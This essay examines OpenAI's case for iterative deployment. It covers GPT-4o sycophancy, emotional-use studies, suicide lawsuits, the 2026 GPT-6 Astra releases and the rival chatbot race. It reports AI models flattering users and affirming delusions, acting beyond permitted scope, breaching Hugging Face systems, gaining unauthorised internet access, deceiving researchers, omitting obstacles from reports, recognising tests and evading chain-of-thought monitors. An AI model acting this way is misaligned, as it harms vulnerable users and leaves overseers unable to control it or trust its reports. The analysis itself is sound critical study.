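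OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, on 2 May, the company also described gaps in its launch process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would let volunteers try a model before release in some cases.

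### What OpenAI knew about emotional use

In the second post-mortem, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than it had seen a year earlier. But on 21 March, five weeks before the update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab had already published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names. They also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies. They concentrated on people who used Advanced Voice Mode to talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample with the heaviest users, who had been among the top 1,000 on at least one day.

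Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier. The signs that the classifiers detected were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at averages would miss this group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had influenced these people or whether something else in their lives had changed.

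*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, a randomised trial, in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers divided them into nine groups, each combining one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the person's life.

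At the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out other causes such as the holidays. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those using either voice did somewhat better than those using text. The engaging voice was associated with a score 0.11 points lower than text on the five-point dependence scale. These advantages shrank with longer daily use, especially for the neutral voice.

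People who spent more time with ChatGPT in the trial were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. This result drew the most concern, but it is a correlation. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. If people who were doing badly tended to drop out, the results would understate the harm.

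Neither study included anyone who reported being under 18. They also didn't compare a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, so they could not have predicted the April failure. But they showed that OpenAI had people working on emotional reliance and methods for detecting it. In May the company acknowledged that it had not yet made this research part of its process for approving launches.

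### The October 2025 estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users who showed signs of serious distress in their conversations (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users reported by Çelebi (2025) in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

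| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Claimed fall in undesired answers in real use | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard on difficult test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50%, then 97% |

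The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. They include people whose messages contained possible signs, not just people with a diagnosis. OpenAI warned that its estimates include some false alarms, which matter a great deal when the shares are this small. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms a week among 800 million users. If OpenAI simply counted flagged users, that error rate would account for most of the 560,000.

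The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In any group of 800 million people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use it.

The claimed improvement followed an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped; some wrote example answers and others rated answers. OpenAI measured the falls of 65% to 80% against the 15 August version of GPT-5, using its own definitions of a good answer. It did not publish how often ChatGPT had given bad answers in real use, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still received one.

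Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their judgements are better evidence than the automated scores because they have relevant training, although OpenAI recruited them. All the measures showed an improvement, so the update probably helped, but it is much less certain by how much.

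### The lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that, to the extent the death had any cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Legal defences are often broad, but "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of its launch tests, which already covered conversations about suicide.

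More families sued that autumn. On 6 November, the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleged that ChatGPT had caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of such cases by the law firm McGuireWoods. The Superior Court of California's coordination order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his case.

Under coordination, one court in San Francisco handles the shared evidence and legal questions in lawsuits from several counties. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, reported that the court found the cases shared questions of law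 and fact. This does not establish that ChatGPT was defective or caused a death.

The litigation was still growing in late 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, which she blamed on the chatbot's design. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical conversations from January onwards. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported that they also say that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life and OpenAI alerted nobody.

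A lawsuit over a different kind of death concerns sycophancy more directly. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication, urged her to keep the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died in February. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available and newer ones were better at recognising urgent situations, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court had ruled on the allegations when that article appeared.

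OpenAI's reply raises the question of why it did not remove GPT-4o sooner. It removed the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Three and a half months earlier, it had published clinicians' ratings showing that GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired answers about mental health. As a partial precaution, OpenAI was by September 2025 testing a system that moved sensitive messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). The system protects a user only if it classifies the message as sensitive, and it may not classify a question about reducing a medicine that way.

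### How long detection and repair took

OpenAI responded much faster to some problems than to others. The table includes only warnings with known dates, and there may have been earlier ones.

| Problem | Warning | Main repair | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sycophantic update | Testers' doubts, before 24 April 2025 | Previous version restored by about 29 April | At least 5 days |
| Emotional reliance | Survey of users, November 2024 | GPT-5 update, 3 October 2025 | More than 10 months |
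| Psychosis and mania | OpenAI's post-mortem, which named mental health as a concern, 2 May 2025 | GPT-5 update, 3 October 2025 | 5 months |
| Suicidal conversations | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | GPT-5 update, 3 October 2025 | 1 to 2 months |

OpenAI dealt with the April update quickly because the fault was obvious, had begun on a known date and could be fixed simply by restoring the old model. Emotional reliance develops over weeks and affects a small minority, and there is no earlier version to restore. Iterative deployment seems to work much better for sudden faults than for slow ones. The last row is the least reliable measure because OpenAI was working on how ChatGPT handled suicide before the Raines sued, so the later update may not have been a response to their lawsuit.

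It is hard to tell whether later models kept the improvements. The GPT-5 of August 2025 met OpenAI's standard on only 27% of difficult cases about psychosis and mania, more than three months after the company had withdrawn the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI chose those cases because models tend to fail them, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations. Still, withdrawing that version had not stopped the next model from affirming delusions. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which should make it easier to notice if a model gets worse. It also warned that future measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so outsiders may not be able to confirm that the improvements lasted.

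### Whether OpenAI could have known earlier

OpenAI argues in its defence that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. The rarity of severe distress supports this argument. At the rates OpenAI estimated in October, a trial of 981 typical users would include, in a given week, about one and a half people with signs of suicidal planning and fewer than one with signs of psychosis or mania. A researcher would need about 143,000 users to expect 100 with signs of psychosis or mania in a week.

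Behaviour that contributes to rare, severe harms can itself be common. The April update changed how GPT-4o answered many people, so a modest test could have shown that it agreed too readily. Researchers already knew to look for sycophancy. In March 2025, Phang and colleagues had cited work from the previous year on chatbots that exploit social cues, including sycophancy, to win better ratings. OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, whose author had worked on testing for other harmful behaviour, concluded that OpenAI had not run the right tests.

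Some critics add that OpenAI had a commercial reason not to look for these harms. Tech Justice Law says that OpenAI designed its models to keep people talking. The post-mortems support the narrower claim that OpenAI trained the update partly on users' approval, which is different from time spent, although it did consider usage patterns in its A/B tests. Rewarding what users like can produce a flattering chatbot whether or not anyone intends to make it addictive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the October changes departed from an earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

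The April episode is therefore weak evidence that only public release could have revealed the fault. Real users had already tried the update in the A/B test, and OpenAI misread the result because it counted their approval. Public release added open complaints from a much larger group. The volunteer trials that OpenAI later proposed might have produced similar complaints from far fewer people, if the company had asked them what was wrong instead of just counting their ratings.

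The defence is stronger for psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Clinicians could have written difficult test conversations before ChatGPT's launch, and a set of about 1,000 was enough to expose the weakness of the August GPT-5. But they could not have known how many users would bring such problems to a chatbot, or how those conversations would develop over weeks. OpenAI needed large-scale use to learn that, but it published no estimate until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

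## Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems, and whether they need public release

The lessons OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's users help with later systems only if they still apply to those systems. The continuity premise is that they will, because AI improves in steps small enough for lessons from one system to hold for the next. Even if the premise is true, developers might be able to learn the same lessons without giving the public access. Events in 2026 bear on both issues. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic withheld or restricted some of their most capable models that year, and OpenAI had serious failures with models the public had never used.

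### Methods that have carried over

RLHF is the clearest example of lessons carrying over to stronger systems, because OpenAI could keep improving the method from InstructGPT to GPT-4 instead of starting again with each more capable model. After a GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, the company promised new tests but kept using the method.

OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for hacking are a more recent example. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, the first model at the Critical level, it built on these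 safeguards and also trained the model to refuse more reliably. Although Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, it refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and it found many of the jailbreaks through its own automated attacks. The example is stronger evidence that lessons carry over than that OpenAI needed a public release to learn them.

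### Why lessons might stop working

Nate Soares doubted that practice with weak systems would help with the one-shot problems he expected. He also thought that some sharp changes in AI would come however continuously developers deployed it. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many of the methods that have worked so far would stop working. RLHF, for example, depends on people recognising the better answer. On this view, years of success with weaker models offer little reassurance, because those models could not deceive their developers for long.

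OpenAI hopes to avoid this by finding safety methods that improve as models do. In its March 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI gave the example of AI-written critiques, which had helped people notice flaws in a model's work. But it acknowledged that using more intelligent AI to align superintelligence was still unproven, and it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI and Soares agree that some lessons will not last, but disagree about whether partial lessons are enough.

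Robert Trager's condition for success, frequent releases with minor changes, is easier to check. OpenAI was releasing models frequently by late 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models in September and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

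A dangerous capability can increase greatly between versions even when a developer releases a new one every few weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra launched less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI test that used recently disclosed flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

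Safety improvements can also disappear from one version to the next. OpenAI put special effort into keeping GPT-6 Astra within its authorised scope. Yet Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two respects.

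GPT-6.2 Astra had some related problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. OpenAI did release this version, so it presumably considered the faults less serious than those of GPT-6.1. Still, OpenAI's training had not reliably preserved what it had achieved two months earlier, even though the models were closely related. The continuity premise concerns whether a lesson still applies to the next system, but a developer also has to train each new system on that lesson and check that the training worked.

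### Failures inside OpenAI in 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described what it had learned from a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model acted outside its permitted limits in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions and not just each step. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity and restored limited access, but acknowledged that the replays could not exactly reproduce the original conditions.

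OpenAI said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience supports two of the premises, since tests missed something important and real use revealed it, but its support for the continuity premise is mixed. OpenAI's habit of watching a model, pausing it and building new tests worked well on the new system, but its existing tests and controls worked less well. This is because many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, and a model that works for days can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

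The post is not evidence for public release, because only people inside OpenAI were using the model. The company could pause it because so few people depended on it. Calling this iterative deployment stretches the term to include restricted access, which many critics of ChatGPT's launch would have gladly accepted.

The next day, OpenAI disclosed its part in a more serious failure. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI's models acted outside their permitted limits during internal cybersecurity tests in July and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

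In one respect the incident supports the continuity premise. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected what the models were doing, but it had not applied them to these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its findings, reports that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it in the same kind of test. It also estimates that OpenAI's current monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. If these estimates are right, protections built for public products also work on an unreleased research model.

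They are probably somewhat too favourable, because OpenAI made them after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. Even if a safeguard would have caught this incident, it may miss future ones.

The incident also showed that a developer can observe a problem without learning from it. An internal team had noticed relevant behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The learning claim depends on a developer acting on what it sees, and more users would not have helped here, because OpenAI already had the information.

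OpenAI acted on the lesson. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. But in September another research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had therefore missed some weaknesses after July, and it found more through deliberate testing, without releasing anything.

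### When models recognise tests and evade monitors

Another weakness of the comparison between Sol and Astra is that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz already considered highly aware of being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought.

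The first of these trends strengthens the case for learning from use, because developers learn less from tests if models behave differently in them. The second weakens that case, because OpenAI relies heavily on these monitors to notice problems in real use and will learn less from that use if models can evade them. Mowshowitz thought that the monitors could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but that they had, or soon would have, little value in the cases that matter most.

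In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says that it measures how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before deployment, and studies what affects this. It also uses several kinds of protection so that it does not depend on any one. This is sensible, but it would help much less if a more capable model weakened several protections at once. Soares's objection applies even if AI improves gradually, because monitoring could become less reliable over a series of modest updates, and a developer might not notice when it had stopped working.

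### Restricted and withheld releases

OpenAI had previously restricted access to new models, with the staged release of GPT-2 and the API's private beta. In its March 2025 post, it anticipated doing so again if a model's risks became unacceptable. It might offer the model only to trusted users or in constrained settings, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

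| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | About 50 organisations | To give defenders a head start |
| OpenAI's long-running model | By July | Limited use inside OpenAI | It had acted outside its permitted limits |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT users and API developers | Critical cyber capabilities |
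| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No public release | Problems with staying in scope and reporting its work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Paying ChatGPT users and API developers, with stricter cyber limits | Critical cyber capabilities |

Anthropic's approach was the most restrictive of the planned releases. According to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, on 7 April it published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could improve their defences before less responsible groups had models with similar capabilities. Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) reported that about 50 organisations had access and contrasted this with OpenAI's broader programme for security work.

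OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time. It began on 3 September with selected organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited only the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Anthropic restricted the whole Mythos model, whereas OpenAI was about to open most of Astra's uses to a large public, although Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened the two launches.

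GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of learning without release. OpenAI cancelled the launch because of faults it found in internal testing. According to Gangwar, these included attempts to deceive researchers. Internal testing cannot find every fault, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what else public use would have revealed.

### What restricted access provides

A developer that restricts access can watch each user more closely and end the deployment more easily. It may also get enough use to discover fairly rare faults. Suppose 50 organisations each have 200 people who give a model ten tasks a day, or 100,000 tasks in total. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would then occur about ten times a day. The developer would still have to recognise the fault, but it would not need hundreds of millions of users for the fault to appear.

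OpenAI has also found ways to predict wider use from use inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of model misbehaviour based on a simulation of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, by then the name of its programming tool. Such forecasts should work best for professional tasks, because the staff do plenty of those, and are less likely to cover the personal questions people ask a chatbot.

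Restricted access can also give defenders time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That gave others nearly four weeks to prepare before the rollout began, a short version of Toner's adaptation buffer. A warning gives everyone notice, but only organisations with access can use the model to find their weaknesses. Others benefit mainly when those organisations fix shared software.

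A head start of a few weeks may not give defenders enough time. Altman said in an interview that models were finding flaws even in hardware, and that he no longer thought people could fix all the bugs, according to The News' *Sam Altman says AI is finding 'Insane' hardware-level bugs we never expected*. He wanted to rebuild the internet's security with AI defences, which would presumably take years. Critics quoted in the article thought that describing AI as too powerful to contain helped OpenAI by shifting responsibility away from the developer. If Altman is right about the bugs, a short head start lets defenders fix the most dangerous flaws but leaves many others unfixed.

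Restrictions also make defenders' work harder. According to Infobae, OpenAI said that the stricter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra hindered some legitimate vulnerability research and made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A programme for trusted users can reduce this problem, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and a small company or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify.

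### What restricted access leaves out

The most obvious loss is the variety of users. In the example of 50 organisations, a fault that appears only when a lonely teenager talks to the model for weeks would probably never occur, however many tasks the staff gave it. Even a large trial can miss the kinds of people who joined ChatGPT later, and it would probably be too small to measure how often users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, which are rare.

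That still doesn't justify opening a new model to everyone on the first day. A developer could start with a few organisations, then admit a more varied group of volunteers, and widen access as it learned. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He worried that gradual rollouts might expose people to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it. Small volunteer trials would reduce this risk but not remove it, and participants would at least know they were in an experiment.

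Restricted access also gives the public little experience of AI. This matters more for schools than for cybersecurity, because a 244-page system card may be useful to security experts and officials, but few teachers or parents will read it.

Outside scrutiny is also weaker, because the developer chooses who can examine its models and what they may look at. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs that OpenAI missed in late May fell outside that period, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account of how it missed them.

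Public release would not have solved this problem. Attempts to jailbreak public chatbots have exposed many faults, but users cannot see a company's internal tests or how its staff responded to a warning. Outside experts can examine a model before release if the developer lets them. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for instance, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. To check the company as well as the model, outside experts would need access to its records and the freedom to choose what to investigate.

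This will matter more if AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about releasing their newest models. Some were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only, according to Tom's Hardware. Internal use would prevent ordinary misuse by the public, but it would not protect the public from the models. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI now treats internal use as a separate stage of deployment and requires a safety review before a model enters it. The review may go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI did not say that anyone outside the organisation had to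 approve it.

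## How rival companies responded

A developer can learn a great deal from a release and still leave the world less safe if the release makes its competitors hurry. Premise 6 of OpenAI's argument is that this harm does not exceed the benefits. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu had each released a chatbot, at least to some users. Few people doubt that ChatGPT contributed to these releases, but there is disagreement about how much earlier it made the race begin and how much caution rivals gave up to keep pace.

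### Google's "code red"

Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that ChatGPT uses, and since 2021 the company had its own conversational model, LaMDA, which it let a small number of people try. Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, reported that employees raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting in December. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told them that Google faced more reputational risk from wrong answers than a small start-up did and was moving more conservatively.

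Google's position changed within weeks. In a New York Times article that month, Grant and Metz reported that managers had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording obtained by the reporters showed that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had redirected numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help to develop and release AI products until a conference in May. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned to review the company's AI strategy. By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to another New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times.

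Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. So part of the caution Google abandoned had protected its business rather than the public. But chatbots also gave false and offensive answers, and Google had a commercial reason to take those faults seriously because it worried about its reputation.

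### Bard and Bing in February 2023

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to "trusted testers", promising a wider release within weeks. Peers wrote "It's about time" in *What Google’s AI Catch-Up Reveals*, a sign that some of the press had become impatient.

The next day Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine and began admitting people from a waiting list. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said at the event that "the race starts today".

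On 8 February journalists noticed a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. According to the chatbot's answer, the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement, so the fall gave Google a reason to move faster as well as to check its work more carefully.

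Bing's chatbot had more serious trouble. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022, and in a conversation of about two hours it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering and lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60.

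This episode supports the learning claim, since Microsoft discovered a fault in real use and contained it ten days after the launch. But testers could have found the same fault by talking to the chatbot for an afternoon. Microsoft could also fix it quickly because the fault appeared only in long conversations, so a simple limit on conversation length could remove most of it.

### Claude, Ernie Bot and Bard's opening in March

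Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had trained a first version in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Even then, it released Claude mainly to businesses, which had to request access, and did not open a chat page to the general public until July.

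Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so Baidu was not defending itself against losing customers to it. Baidu showed recorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and its shares fell by more than 6% that day. It opened the chatbot to selected users at first, and to the Chinese public at the end of August. Other large Chinese technology companies also rushed to build chatbots, according to Quartz (2025).

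Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, again with a waiting list. Quartz, summarising a Wired investigation, reported that Google had given its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, one of the managers responsible, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed". In April Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. By mid-May, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft and Google had both dropped their waiting lists.

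### Why a visible success changes decisions

Rivals already knew how to build a chatbot before November 2022, and their executives learned from ChatGPT mainly that the public wanted one. That could reverse a decision to delay a release. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company expects to lose $2 billion in reputation and legal trouble if it releases a chatbot before it is ready, but would lose $20 billion in business by waiting a year if the public turns out to want chatbots. An executive who thinks there is a 5% chance of such demand expects waiting to cost $1 billion, and waits. After a competitor's chatbot attracts millions of users, the executive may raise that chance to 60%. The expected cost of waiting is then $12 billion, so the company releases its chatbot even though it is no safer than before.

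A rival's success can also lower the damage a company expects from releasing early. ChatGPT made things up, and people used it anyway. According to The Internet Patrol, Google's leaders came to think the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". If that belief halves the expected damage, from $2 billion to $1 billion, release becomes worthwhile at a 5% chance of demand instead of 10%.

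On this account, ChatGPT's success mattered more than the fact that it was released. Meta had put a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for adults in the United States in August 2022, and no company declared an emergency. In *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, Capelouto (2023) attributed the "arms race" among technology companies to how easy ChatGPT was to use, and quoted a researcher who called it a "user experience breakthrough". OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so successful, so it could hardly have foreseen how its rivals would react.

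The same pressure later affected OpenAI. In December 2025, Altman issued his own "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) reported that his memo promised a new reasoning model the following week, and suggested that this time OpenAI's staff might have to cancel their holidays. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its commitment to pause development. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Even if each company is judging its own position correctly, all of them can end up with less time than they would have liked.

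### Which safety steps companies shortened

The most detailed evidence of lower standards comes from a slide presentation that the New York Times reviewed in January 2023. The article, as reprinted by Khaleej Times, described a "Green Lane" process at Google that pushed staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. It kept accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products it aimed to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them.

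Altman objected on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", called the change disappointing, and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. He was probably right about the word, but Google had changed its policy after OpenAI's release, and a developer has to account for effects like this when it decides whether to release a model.

The slides are good evidence of what Google's managers intended, but they do not show what its reviewers stopped doing. The New York Times reported that the consequences were not yet clear, and a Google spokesperson said the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was safe. Google's own analysis suggested that it could not safely relax its reviews much, because its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content performed worse than OpenAI's, according to figures OpenAI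 had published.

A Bloomberg investigation in April 2023 gave more direct evidence of a decision. Drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, it reported that a Google AI governance manager had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. The manager said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. The two accounts agree that reviewers objected and Google went ahead, but this does not prove that Google skipped any tests.

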